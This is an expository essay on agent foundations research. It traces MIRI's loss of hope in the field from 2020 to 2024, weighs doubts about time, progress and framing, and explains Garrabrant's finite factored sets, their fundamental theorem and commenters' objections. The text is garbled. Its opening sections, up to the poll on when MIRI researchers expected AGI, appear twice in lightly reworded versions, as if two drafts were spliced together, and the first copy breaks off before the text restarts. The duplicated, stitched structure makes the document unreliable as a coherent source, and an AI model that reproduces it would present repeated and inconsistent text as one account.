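# Agent foundations research on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, 2021 to 2023

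## What agent foundations research is, and why MIRI lost hope in 2021 and 2022

Agent foundations is the mathematical and conceptual study of what agents, goals, beliefs and decisions are. Its practitioners hope the results will make advanced AI easier to align, which means getting it to pursue what people actually want. They start from a standard model of rational choice and the cases where that model fails.

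In the standard model, an agent keeps a list of hypotheses about its environment and assigns each hypothesis h a prior probability P(h). When it makes an observation o, it updates by Bayes' rule: P(h | o) is proportional to P(o | h) · P(h). It then takes the action with the highest expected utility, averaging over the hypotheses by their new probabilities. The model assumes that the agent stands outside its environment, like someone playing a video game, with a fixed channel for actions going in and observations coming out. It also assumes that the true environment is on the agent's list, which researchers call realizability. The model's guarantees depend on realizability. Suppose we penalise each prediction by −log of the probability the agent gave to what happened. If the agent gave the true environment prior probability w, its total penalty will never exceed that of a predictor that knew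 the truth from the start by more than log(1/w), however long it runs. If the true environment is missing from the list, w is 0 and the bound is infinite.

A real machine is part of the world it reasons about, and smaller than that world. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, surveys the problems this creates for an agent. The agent's models have to fit inside the world they describe, so no hypothesis can describe the environment in full, which violates the realizability assumption. The agent also has no clean function from actions to outcomes to maximise, because a program with fixed code will output one particular action, and it is unclear what "the outcome if it had acted otherwise" refers to. It also has to reason about itself as a physical system whose parts can change or conflict. The Alignment Forum's page on *Agent Foundations* adds the problem of logical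 uncertainty, which arises when an agent does not know everything its beliefs imply.

Only a handful of people worked on this in 2021. Most had ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and that made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. Garrabrant, who developed finite factored sets, and Demski were on its staff. MIRI also supported Vanessa Kosoy, who built infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning without realizability, with Alexander Appel. John Wentworth worked on selection theorems and natural abstractions, and Andrew Critch worked on the boundaries of living systems. They published mostly in posts on LessWrong, a public discussion forum, and on its sister site for alignment researchers, the Alignment Forum, where readers' comments took the place of peer review.

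### MIRI's statements from 2020 to 2024

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020) is the first record of its pessimism. Nate Soares, then executive director, wrote that a research project had "largely failed". He was referring to an engineering-heavy programme that MIRI had begun in 2017 and kept mostly unpublished. It was separate from agent foundations, though some readers took his remark as a verdict on that work. The programme sought a new basis for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections by which neural networks learn. Soares meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in the programme to keep their main effort there. He could not tell whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the domain or the underlying theory, and outsiders could not tell either because the work was private.

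In the same document, MIRI named two pieces of agent foundations research, infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, as its most interesting public work of the year. Cartesian frames treat the line between agent and environment as dependent on how one divides up a situation. A staff member later corrected the misreading on LessWrong, explaining that MIRI was scaling back the 2017 directions, not the projects linked to agent foundations.

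MIRI later reported that the Agent Foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, and that nobody tried to expand it. MIRI's total spending fell from a peak of $7.7 million in 2020 to a low of $5.4 million in 2022, and MIRI (2024) cited "scaled-back alignment research ambitions" as one reason it had not needed to raise money. The drop somewhat overstates how much MIRI cut back, because the 2020 figure includes the cost of moving staff during the pandemic.

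In late 2021 MIRI published a series of conversations between its leaders and other alignment researchers. One participant asked Yudkowsky how he would redeploy the researchers they could influence if the decision were his, and he replied that he did not know. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. The option he saw left was to prepare for a "miracle", meaning a surprise that proved his model of the problem wrong in a favourable way.

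On 1 April 2022, he published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, so people should aim to fail with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity in bits, with a project earning one bit if it doubles the odds of survival, p/(1−p), where p is the probability. Going from a probability of 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 therefore earns about as much as going from a third to a half. By this measure, work still counts when success looks very unlikely.

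Because the post was dated April Fool's Day, readers argued over how much of it he meant. A MIRI staff member clarified in a comment, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, that the title was a joke, since a gloomy estimate is not an organisational strategy. So was the answer to the final question, in which Yudkowsky pretends to confirm that the whole post is an April Fool's joke. The rest was his honest view. MIRI did not require its researchers to share it, and not all of them did. In a survey a year earlier, three MIRI researchers had put the chance of catastrophe between 66% and 70%, and two had put it at 96% or above. Five answers are too few to generalise about the staff, but they show that the near-certainty was not unanimous. Among the replies, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* grants the premises for the sake of argument but objects that the attitude is demotivating.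 In card games, an "out" is a card that could still win the game.

Yudkowsky gave his reasons that June in *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points about artificial general intelligence (AGI). He wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Without one, he argued, they have to get the first dangerously capable system right, because a failure at that level kills everyone and leaves no chance to learn from repeated mistakes, as ordinary science does. He also thought that the field of AI safety was making no real progress and would not recognise it if it came.

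MIRI publicly changed course in January 2024, when its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes this shift as reflecting less hope of solving alignment in time and more hope of an international agreement to stop frontier AI development. Lisa Thiergart, also at MIRI, disagreed in a note attached to the January update. She argued that research was still MIRI's comparative advantage in the longer run, and that its experience in agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

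Six months later, MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that the Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had grown steadily more pessimistic about "this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". Senior staff had considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funding, but decided against both. MIRI called the change "parting ways", while Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, posted that August, that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had been out of work for over a month, after a half-year in which the decision process and then the search for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time.

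These statements record the judgement of a few people who knew agent foundations well and had funded it. None of them reports a refuted theorem or a failed test. Their judgement is some evidence, but "MIRI lost hope" covers at least three different doubts, and some could be right and others wrong.

### Too little time

Soares quantified the first doubt in a July 2022 survey of other people's alignment plans. He credited Garrabrant and Kosoy with working on aspects of cognition that are both confusing and important. But at the pace of the previous decade, he expected such research to take a century to yield an understanding of minds good enough to align them.

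Most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll in autumn 2023 on when they expected AGI. The median answer was 9 years, and the majority said under ten. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one answer of 52. To fit Soares's century of research into 9 years, the work would have had to go about eleven times faster, though I would not rely heavily on that ratio.

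## What agent foundations research is, and why MIRI lost hope in 2021 and 2022

Agent foundations is the mathematical and conceptual study of what agents, goals, beliefs and decisions are. Its researchers hope the results will make it easier to align advanced AI, that is, to get it to pursue what people want. They start from a standard model of rational choice and the places where it fails.

In the standard model, an agent has a list of hypotheses about its environment and assigns each hypothesis h a prior probability P(h). When it makes an observation o, it updates by Bayes' rule, so P(h | o) is proportional to P(o | h) · P(h). It then takes the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over the hypotheses using their updated probabilities. The first assumption of this model is that the agent is outside its environment, like someone playing a video game, and sends actions and receives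 observations through a fixed channel. The second, which researchers call realizability, is that the true environment is on the agent's list.

The guarantees depend on realizability, the assumption that the truth is on the agent's list of hypotheses. Suppose the penalty for each prediction is −log of the probability the agent gave to what happened. If the agent gave the truth prior probability w, its total penalty will never exceed that of a predictor that knew the truth from the start by more than log(1/w), however long it runs. If the truth is missing from the list, w is 0 and the bound is infinite.

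A real machine is part of the world it reasons about, and smaller than that world. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, surveys the problems this creates for an agent. The agent's models have to fit inside the environment, so no hypothesis can describe the environment in full, and realizability fails. The agent also has no clean function from actions to outcomes to maximise, because a program with fixed code will output one particular action, and it is unclear what "the outcome if it had acted otherwise" refers to. It also has to reason about itself as a physical system, with parts that can change or work against each other. The Alignment Forum's page on *Agent Foundations* adds the problem of logical uncertainty, which arises when an agent does not know everything its own beliefs imply.

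Only a handful of people worked on agent foundations in 2021. Most had some tie to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 and that made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. Garrabrant, who developed finite factored sets, and Demski were on its staff. MIRI also supported Vanessa Kosoy, who with Alexander Appel built infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning without realizability. John Wentworth worked on selection theorems and natural abstractions, and Andrew Critch on the boundaries of living systems. They mostly published posts on LessWrong, a public discussion forum, and on its sister site for alignment researchers, the Alignment Forum, where readers' comments took the place of peer review.

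### MIRI's statements from 2020 to 2024

The record of MIRI's pessimism begins with *2020 Updates and Strategy*, published in December 2020, in which Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that a research project had "largely failed". The project was an engineering-heavy programme that MIRI had begun in 2017 and kept mostly unpublished. It was separate from agent foundations, though some readers took Soares's statement as a verdict on that work. The project aimed to find a new basis for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method of repeated small corrections by which neural networks learn. By "failed" Soares meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in the project to keep their main effort there. He could not tell whether the execution, the difficulty of the domain or the underlying theory was to blame, and neither could outsiders,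 because the work was private.

In the same document, MIRI named two pieces of agent foundations research, infra-Bayesianism and Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, as its most interesting public work of the year. Cartesian frames treat the boundary between agent and environment as depending on how one divides up a situation. A staff member later corrected the misreading on LessWrong, explaining that MIRI was scaling back the 2017 directions, not the projects linked to agent foundations.

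MIRI later reported that its Agent Foundations team stayed the same size through 2021 and 2022, and that no one tried to expand it. Spending across the whole organisation fell from a peak of $7.7 million in 2020 to a low of $5.4 million in 2022, and MIRI (2024) cited "scaled-back alignment research ambitions" as one reason it had not needed to raise money. The drop somewhat overstates how much MIRI scaled back, because the 2020 figure includes the cost of moving staff during the pandemic.

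In late 2021 MIRI published conversations between its leaders and other alignment researchers. One participant asked Yudkowsky how he would reassign the researchers they could influence if the decision were his, and he replied that he did not know. He called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought they could only prepare for a "miracle", meaning a surprise that proved his model of the problem wrong in a favourable way.

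Then, on 1 April 2022, he published a post whose title announced that MIRI had adopted a "Death With Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, so people should aim to fail with slightly more dignity, which he measured in bits. A project earns one bit if it doubles the odds of survival, p/(1−p), where p is the probability of survival. Raising that probability from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 earns about as much as raising it from a third to a half, so work still counts when success looks very unlikely.

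Given the date, readers argued over how much of the post Yudkowsky meant. A MIRI staff member answered in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. The title was a joke, because a gloomy estimate is not an organisational strategy, and so was the answer to the final question, in which Yudkowsky pretends to confirm that the whole post is an April Fool's joke. The rest was his honest view. MIRI did not require its researchers to share it, and not all of them did. Of the five who had answered a survey a year earlier, three put the chance of catastrophe between 66% and 70%, and two put it at 96% or above, though five answers are too few to judge the staff as a whole. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, one of the replies, grants the premises for the sake of argument but objects that the attitude is demotivating. In card games, an "out" is a card that could still win the game.

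Yudkowsky gave his reasons that June in *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 numbered points about artificial general intelligence (AGI). He wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, so he was not claiming that alignment was impossible. Without such a textbook, he argued, researchers have to get the first dangerously capable system right, because a failure at that level kills everyone, whereas in ordinary science they can be wrong many times. He also thought that people working on AI safety were making no real progress and would not recognise it if they did.

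MIRI publicly changed course in January 2024, when its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) summarizes the shift as less hope of solving alignment in time and more hope of an international agreement to stop frontier AI development. Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a note attached to the January update, arguing that research was still MIRI's comparative advantage in the longer run and that its experience in agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks to support regulation.

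Six months later, MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that the Agent Foundations researchers, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had grown steadily more pessimistic about "this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". Senior staff had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funding, but decided against both. The newsletter described the change as "parting ways", while Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, posted that August, that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. By then he had been out of a job for over a month, and the decision process and then the search for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time over the previous half-year.

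These statements record the judgement of a few people who knew the work well and had funded it. Their judgement is some evidence, but none of the statements reports a refuted theorem or a failed test of agent foundations. "MIRI lost hope" also combines separate doubts, some of which could be right even if others are wrong.

### Too little time

In a July 2022 survey of other people's alignment plans, Soares credited Garrabrant and Kosoy with studying aspects of cognition that are both confusing and important. But he thought there was too little time for such research. At the pace of the previous decade, he expected it to take a century to yield an understanding of minds good enough to align them.

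MIRI's researchers expected to have much less than a century. Most of them answered a poll in autumn 2023, and their median estimate was 9 years until AGI. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one answer of 52. If AGI were 9 years away, research that needed a century would have had to go about eleven times faster to finish in time. That ratio deserves little weight, because the century is one man's extrapolation, with no working shown, and the poll records what people at one unusually worried organisation believed in 2023. But even if the research needed only 50 years and AGI were 27 years away, the research would still finish too late.

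Soares himself raised the reply that early breakthroughs might shorten the path to later ones, or that fifty people might succeed where three to six had not. MIRI had made no effort to expand its own team. But Soares said money was not the obstacle, since MIRI already funded, or had offered to fund, almost every researcher he saw doing original work of this kind.

When MIRI (2024) posted its June newsletter on LessWrong, a reader argued that the new strategy conflicted with the decision to close the team. A pause in AI development is useful because of what researchers do with the extra time, so an organisation that campaigns for one should want work on slow problems to continue. Soares and Yudkowsky had a partial answer, which was that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence, but should first enhance human cognition and leave the problem to smarter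 successors. The reader had anticipated this and replied that those successors would want as much prior work as possible. MIRI's stated reason for closing the team is therefore strongest if its campaign for a pause fails.

### Too little progress

Soares did not think the results so far were large enough to make up for the slow pace. He sorted the plans in his survey by whether they attacked what he regards as the central difficulty, the "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities begin to generalise far beyond its training but its alignment does not. He thought about three MIRI-supported approaches attacked part of it. Natural abstractions might also help if it succeeded far beyond his expectations, as might a sufficiently ambitious effort to understand the inner workings of neural networks. He expected small safety gains at most from two others, and thought nine or more assumed the difficulty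 away or tried to avoid it. Agent foundations ranked near the top, but he still judged that it addressed too little of the problem, too slowly, to raise humanity's chances by much.

Paul Christiano, who led the Alignment Research Center, commented under Soares's survey to criticize the standard it used, Soares's sense of where the hard part of alignment lies. He wrote that this sense had not yet had much contact with reality or with formal reasoning, and was probably too imprecise to set research priorities. Christiano preferred to work on the hardest difficulties that one can state concretely, and not to grow too pessimistic about a direction until one can see where it gets stuck. If he is right, both Soares's discouraging estimate and his high ranking of agent foundations deserve somewhat less weight.

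In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser that was still active in January 2026, an employee offered a kinder personal opinion, calling the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". The employee said the team had produced a lot of good research and many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The same employee thought that a more ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. The employee was answering sceptical donors, so had reason to be generous, and influencing a discussion is a lesser achievement than making progress on alignment. Even so, by this account, the small team that MIRI chose not to expand produced more than its large project did.

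### The wrong questions

Stuart Armstrong came close to doubting that the field was asking the right questions, in which case more time and more people would not help. Soares did not share this doubt. Armstrong had been a MIRI research associate and had spent years on the theory of how an AI's goals should carry over to new situations. By 2022 he had concluded that the key insights did not lie in philosophy, mathematics or modelling, which had been useful but had "(temporarily?) run their course". He had turned to experiments with image classifiers. In one, a classifier is shown a smiling face with the word SAD written on it and should ask a person which feature counts. Soares replied that the ability to ask about ambiguous data was worth having, but that it shed little light on how to make a highly capable system pursue any chosen goal at all.

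Other researchers have since come to think that existing methods are enough to align AI. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer itself disagrees, arguing that some of the biggest problems are far from solved. But if the optimists are right, aligning AI doesn't require a theory of agency, though such a theory might still be interesting for other reasons.

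Wentworth had written the fullest defence of agent foundations, *Why Agent Foundations?*, in March 2022. He starts with the obvious plan of having people label outcomes as good or bad and training an AI to pursue the good ones. The AI then learns to pursue either what looks good to the labellers or some proxy for goodness that matched the labels only in training. Both are tolerable approximations until a powerful system optimises for them. Then Goodhart's law applies: a proxy stops being a good proxy once it becomes a target. His example is a Soviet factory that made tiny useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and huge useless ones when they rewarded weight.

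Wentworth argues, against a common view, that some measures do not fail in this way. Suppose engineers want a device whose stray radio signal Y reveals nothing about its internal signal X. Requiring zero correlation between the two would rule out only linear relationships. If X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y = X², the correlation is zero, yet Y reveals whether X is 0. If the engineers instead require zero mutual information, X and Y are independent, and no analysis of Y can recover anything about X. Wentworth calls a definition that survives this kind of pressure a "True Name". He wants True Names for optimisation, goals, world models, abstraction and the other components of agency, so that researchers could, for instance, inspect a trained system for goals its makers did not intend.

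The example shows that such definitions exist, but not that "goal" or "human values" has one, and Wentworth himself hedges on the second ("insofar as such a thing exists"). Even with the right definition, a device may not be secure, because an adversary who cannot use the radio signal may find a different leak that nobody modelled. Wentworth also concedes that competitive markets solved the nail problem long before anyone had a theory of markets, so people might stumble on alignment without True Names. He answers that people also got markets and encryption badly wrong along the way, and that with AI the failures would look fine at first. This answer relies on Yudkowsky's premise of a single critical try, and someone who expects many safe attempts has much less reason to insist on foundations first.

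It is also unclear how to tell whether this research is going well. Scientists can check their claims against observations and mathematicians can prove theirs, but Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the field as not really science or mathematics. The anonymous critic who wrote the highest-rated reply thanked him for trying but was left "deeply unsatisfied". Wentworth's test for a True Name requires both a proof and evidence from real systems that whatever meets the definition also behaves as the ordinary concept would lead one to expect. People still disagreed about how much empirical support to demand in June 2026, when a LessWrong post linking to Wentworth's essay dismissed the call for "empirical grounding" as a "meaningless valley of compromise".

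Some participants in these debates would loosen the field's tie to alignment. One such view holds that people came to the subject from alignment and study it in the hope of helping, but that the research itself should aim to understand agents and need not directly answer how to make AI beneficial. This is a reasonable way to run a theoretical science, but it gives a funder who expects AGI within ten years little reason to put the work first.

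## A proved theorem: Garrabrant's finite factored sets

Finite factored sets are a tool for working out which variables come before others. Garrabrant presented them in May 2021 as an alternative to Judea Pearl's causal graphs, the standard mathematics of cause and effect, and hoped to use them to model agents that are part of their environment. He proved his main result, so it holds whether or not one trusts MIRI's judgement about the field, but the proof doesn't show how much the result helps with modelling agents.

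### Pearl's causal graphs

In Pearl's graphs, each variable is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means the first directly influences the second. The arrows never form a loop. Suppose rain and a sprinkler can each make a pavement wet, so arrows run from both to the wet pavement. Rain and the sprinkler are independent, so learning about one does not change the probability of the other. But once someone knows the pavement is wet, learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain more likely.

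Pearl's general test for independence is d-separation. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2025) defines it using walks through the graph that may follow arrows in either direction. A collider is a node on the walk with both neighbouring arrows pointing into it, like the wet pavement. X and Y are d-connected given Z if some walk between them has all its colliders in Z and all its other nodes outside Z. If no such walk exists, they are d-separated. X and Y are d-separated given Z exactly when they are independent given Z in every probability distribution that fits the graph.

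Researchers can also run the test in reverse by listing the independences in their data and looking for graphs whose d-separations match. If rain and the sprinkler are independent but become dependent given the wet pavement, then the arrows point towards the pavement (assuming no hidden common causes). So researchers can sometimes infer the direction of causation without an experiment.

Garrabrant objected in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) that this inference uses more than statistics, because someone has already chosen the variables. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom will reason from the wrong variables. He gave another example under the transcript of his talk, *Finite Factored Sets* (2021): a researcher studying smoking, tar and cancer could instead record the total amount of "bad stuff" in the body and the ratio of tar to cancer. Pearl's method depends on that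 choice, and the data do not show which choice is right.

The obvious remedy, considering every variable that can be defined on the possible outcomes, brings in many variables that are functions of one another, which causal graphs handle badly. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Let X list the energies of all the particles in a gas, let Y be their mean, which fixes the temperature, and let Z be a noisy thermometer reading. X gives no further information about Z once Y is known, and Y gives none once X is known, because X determines Y. In a causal graph, the two corresponding d-separations would together imply that Z is independent of both X and Y. But the thermometer reading does depend on temperature, so no causal graph matches all the independences.

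### Factorizations, histories and the theorem

Garrabrant starts with a finite set S of possible worlds. A variable is a partition of S, which divides S into non-overlapping parts. Two worlds in the same part have the same value. A factorization of S is a set of partitions, called factors, such that choosing one part from each factor always picks out exactly one world. Each factor must have more than one part. A finite factored set is S together with a factorization of S.

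The set {0, 1, 2, 3} has four factorizations:

- one factor that separates all four numbers: {0}, {1}, {2}, {3};
- small or large, {0, 1} and {2, 3}, with even or odd, {0, 2} and {1, 3};
- small or large, {0, 1} and {2, 3}, with outer or inner, {0, 3} and {1, 2};
- even or odd, {0, 2} and {1, 3}, with outer or inner, {0, 3} and {1, 2}.

"Small" and "odd", for example, pick out 1. Not every pair of partitions works. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the theory in his newsletter, gives the example of a menu of chai, caesar salad, lasagna, lava cake, sprite and strawberry sorbet. The type of food and its temperature factorize the menu, but the starting letter and the temperature do not, because lasagna and lava cake are both hot and both start with "L".

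The number of factorizations grows quickly with the size of the set, except that a set with a prime number of elements has only one. A set of six elements has 61, and a set of 24 has more than 4 × 10²¹. Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences did not list these numbers, and added them himself.

The history of a variable X is the smallest set of factors whose values determine X. Garrabrant illustrates the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. If the factors are the cells of the starting grid, the history of a cell after one step is the block of nine starting cells centered on it, and after two steps, a block of 25. He compares a variable's history to the past light cone in physics, the region of spacetime that could have influenced an event.

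X and Y are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. X is before Y if Y's history contains every factor in X's history, and strictly before Y if Y's history also contains other factors.

Conditioning on an event can change a variable's history. If two independent coins are flipped and someone learns only that they match, each coin's value determines the other's, so the history of either coin given this information includes both. In general, the history of X given an event E is the smallest set of factors that meets two requirements. First, within E, the values of these factors determine X. Second, combining the values of these factors from any world in E with the values of all the other factors from any other world in E always gives a world in E. X and Y are orthogonal given Z if, for every value of Z, their histories given that value share no factor.

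The fundamental theorem connects these definitions to probability. A distribution factorizes over the set if the factors are independent, so that the probability of a world is the product of the probabilities of its parts. The theorem states that X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if, in every distribution that factorizes over the set,

P(x, z) · P(y, z) = P(x, y, z) · P(z)

for all values x, y and z. This equation is the usual definition of conditional independence, written so that it still makes sense when P(z) = 0.

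One direction is fairly easy, since variables that depend on separate sources of randomness are independent. For the other, Garrabrant writes the probability of each event as a polynomial with one unknown for each part of each factor. Conditional independence becomes an equation between products of these polynomials. If the equation holds for every distribution, the two sides must be the same polynomial, because a nonzero polynomial cannot be zero throughout a region. Polynomials split into irreducible pieces in only one way, as whole numbers split into primes, and he uses this to show that no factor can belong to both histories.

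### The two-bit example

Let X be the first of two bits and Y the second, and let V be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose that X and V are orthogonal and that V is not constant. Then X comes strictly before Y. Writing H(X) for the history of X, the proof goes:

1. Y and V together determine X, so H(X) lies inside the union of H(Y) and H(V).
2. H(X) shares nothing with H(V), so all of H(X) lies inside H(Y).
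3. X and Y together determine V, so by the same reasoning all of H(V) lies inside H(Y).
4. V varies, so H(V) contains at least one factor. That factor is in H(Y) but not in H(X), so H(Y) is strictly larger than H(X).

The proof covers every factored set that could lie behind the two bits, including ones with hidden factors that the bits do not reveal.

Suppose X and V are independent, with P(X=1) = 0.3 and P(V=1) = 0.2. Y is 1 when X is 1 and X and Y match, or when X is 0 and they differ, so P(Y=1) = 0.3 · 0.8 + 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.38. X and Y are both 1 with probability 0.3 · 0.8 = 0.24. If they were independent, that probability would be 0.3 · 0.38 = 0.114, so they are dependent. With only X and Y as variables, Pearl's method cannot infer which comes first, because an arrow in either direction or a hidden common cause would explain the dependence equally well. Garrabrant's method also uses the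 independence of X and V to infer that X is before Y.

If P(V=1) is 0.5 instead, P(Y=1) is also 0.5, and X and Y are both 1 with probability 0.15, which equals 0.3 · 0.5. X is then independent of Y as well as of V in the data. If both independences were orthogonalities, H(X) would lie inside H(Y) and also share no factors with it. H(X) would then be empty and X would be constant, which it isn't, so no factored set fits. One of the two independences is a coincidence, but it is impossible to tell which from the data, because Y and V are now interchangeable.

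If P(X=1) = p and P(V=1) = q, the difference between P(X=1, Y=1) and P(X=1) · P(Y=1) is p(1−p)(1−2q). As long as X varies, this is zero only when q = 1/2, so the coincidence disappears at any other value of q. Garrabrant therefore assumes that probabilities are in "general position", meaning that the data contain no independences beyond those that the structure forces. Pearl's method needs a similar assumption.

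But probabilities of exactly 1/2 do occur. The commenter cousin_it gave the example of X = "above median height" and Y = "above median age". Because both have probability 1/2, X is independent of V, however height and age are related. The inference would put height before age, and by symmetry age before height. Garrabrant answered that people should avoid probabilities of 1/2 in this framework unless they have a specific reason to use them. This restricts the framework's use, since researchers often split data at the median. Encryption relies on the same coincidence. Combining a message with a key of fair random bits gives a result that is independent of the message, even though it was computed from the message.

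### What "before" means

Paul Christiano explained factored sets for people who already know causal graphs. In a causal model, each variable can be written as a fixed function of its parents and its own noise variable. Factored sets keep the independent noise variables but drop the graph, so any function of the noise counts as a variable. A variable's history is then the set of noise variables it depends on. He thought the contrast between factored sets and ordinary variables, which the name emphasises, was "basically a red herring".

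In Shah's simple example, rain can make a pavement wet. The factors are the answers to "did it rain?", "if it rained, did the pavement get wet?" and "if it didn't rain, did the pavement get wet?" The history of rain contains only the first factor, while the history of the wet pavement contains all three. So rain is before the wet pavement, as it should be.

In other cases the ordering looks wrong. Cousin_it imagined ten envelopes with numbers inside. In one story, Alice looks in three and Bob looks in all ten. In another, Alice looks in three and tells Bob, who then opens the other seven. In a third, Bob opens all ten and tells Alice the numbers in three. Alice's knowledge is strictly before Bob's in all three stories, even the last, where she learned everything from him. Cousin_it concluded that "before" means something more like "depends on fewer basic facts".

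Christiano partly defended the definition, arguing that the contents of three envelopes seem to be upstream of the contents of ten. He also argued that the strange result depends on assuming that nobody can make a mistake, because if Alice might misread a number, her perception has its own source of noise and is no longer strictly before Bob's.

Garrabrant partly agreed with cousin_it, and said this was one reason he spoke of time rather than causation. He viewed a variable as nothing more than the information it carries, so how Alice got hers doesn't matter. When cousin_it asked what a scientist could conclude from "X is before Y", Garrabrant began, "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign." He then suggested several answers. The clearest was that anything useless for learning about Y is also useless for learning about X.

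I think cousin_it was right about time, based on Garrabrant's own example of a machine with two cells. At each step, the first cell keeps its value, and the second changes to show whether the two cells differed. If the cells start at X and V from the two-bit example, the second cell holds Y after one step, and Y's history contains both factors. After two steps it holds V again, and V's history contains only one factor. By Garrabrant's definition, the cell's state at step two is therefore strictly before its state at step one. Garrabrant can reply that the cell at step two holds the same information as at the start, so it is the same variable. That reply is consistent, but it gives up the ordinary meaning of "before".

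The ordering makes more sense as a ranking of concepts. Suppose a symbol is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. Following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, one could also call it "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and "bleen" otherwise. In general position, colour is independent of number but not of grueness, so the method puts colour before grueness, ranking it as the more basic concept from statistics alone. This connects to natural abstractions, though the method only compares variables and does not pick out the useful ones.

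Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reviewed the talk in the site's review of 2021 posts. He had thought about factored sets a lot but kept returning to Pearl's diagrams. He wasn't sure why, but suspected it was partly because he dislikes combinatorics, the branch of mathematics Garrabrant used to present the idea. This is only one reader's experience, but a framework meant to replace causal graphs as a way of thinking has to be easy to use.

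### Open questions and later work

Garrabrant left open whether a computer could always decide if one variable must come before another. A program can disprove a claim that one must by finding a factored set that fits the data but in which the claim is false. To confirm the claim by search, the program would need a limit on the size of the sets it has to check. Such a limit exists, because only finitely many sets differ in ways that matter, but he did not know how to compute it. Even with a known limit, the search might be far too slow.

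He also needed S to be finite. He conjectured that the theorem would hold for finitely many factors of any size, but expected it to fail for infinitely many. In an infinite series of coin flips, "all heads" and "all tails" both depend on every flip, so their histories overlap. But in any distribution where the flips are independent, at least one of the two events has probability zero, which makes them trivially independent. Mayer, who first developed his theory as a master's thesis at the University of Bonn, proved a version of the theorem that allows infinitely many factors and continuous variables. He fixes a reference distribution and ignores anything to which it gives probability zero. In the coin example, at least one of the two events then has an empty history, so the histories no longer overlap.

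Garrabrant's most developed idea for embedded agents concerns counterfactuals. In the two-bit model with factors X and V, the question "What if X had been 1?" has a definite answer, because one can change X, leave V alone and see what happens to Y. The same question about Y has no definite answer, since changing either X or V could make Y equal 1. Garrabrant calls a variable "counterfactable" if its value fixes every factor in its history, an idea he returned to in a 2022 post, "Counterfactability". This explains why some questions about what would have happened seem clear and others don't. But it assumes a factorization, and an agent that wants to know what would follow from a different action still has to find the right one.

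He also proposed a definition of observation, under which an agent observes an event if its choice cannot affect whether the event happens and, when the event does not happen, its choice affects nothing it cares about. Suppose a predictor will reward an agent if a coin lands heads, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. By this definition, the agent does not observe that the coin landed tails, because its choice on tails also affects whether it is rewarded on heads.

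Garrabrant also hoped to work out which mathematical facts come before others by combining factored sets with logical induction, his earlier method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. The coincidence at 1/2 is a serious obstacle here, because he expected four equally likely possibilities to turn up many times in logical induction, and the framework has no reasonable way to represent them.

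*Factored Space Models* (December 2024) restated the theory in terms of random variables and renamed orthogonality "structural independence". Garrabrant and colleagues showed how to turn any causal graph into a factored space. For the variables in the graph, structural independence then matches d-separation, and "strictly before" matches being an ancestor. Their theorem therefore includes Pearl's as a special case and extends it to functions of the variables. They also proved that an independence is structural if it holds throughout even a small region of the distributions that factorize.

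They also credit an earlier method, published by Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens in 2017, that infers causes from independences between functions of variables. It covers only two binary variables, but Garrabrant's best-known example has the same setting, so his larger contribution is the general theory.

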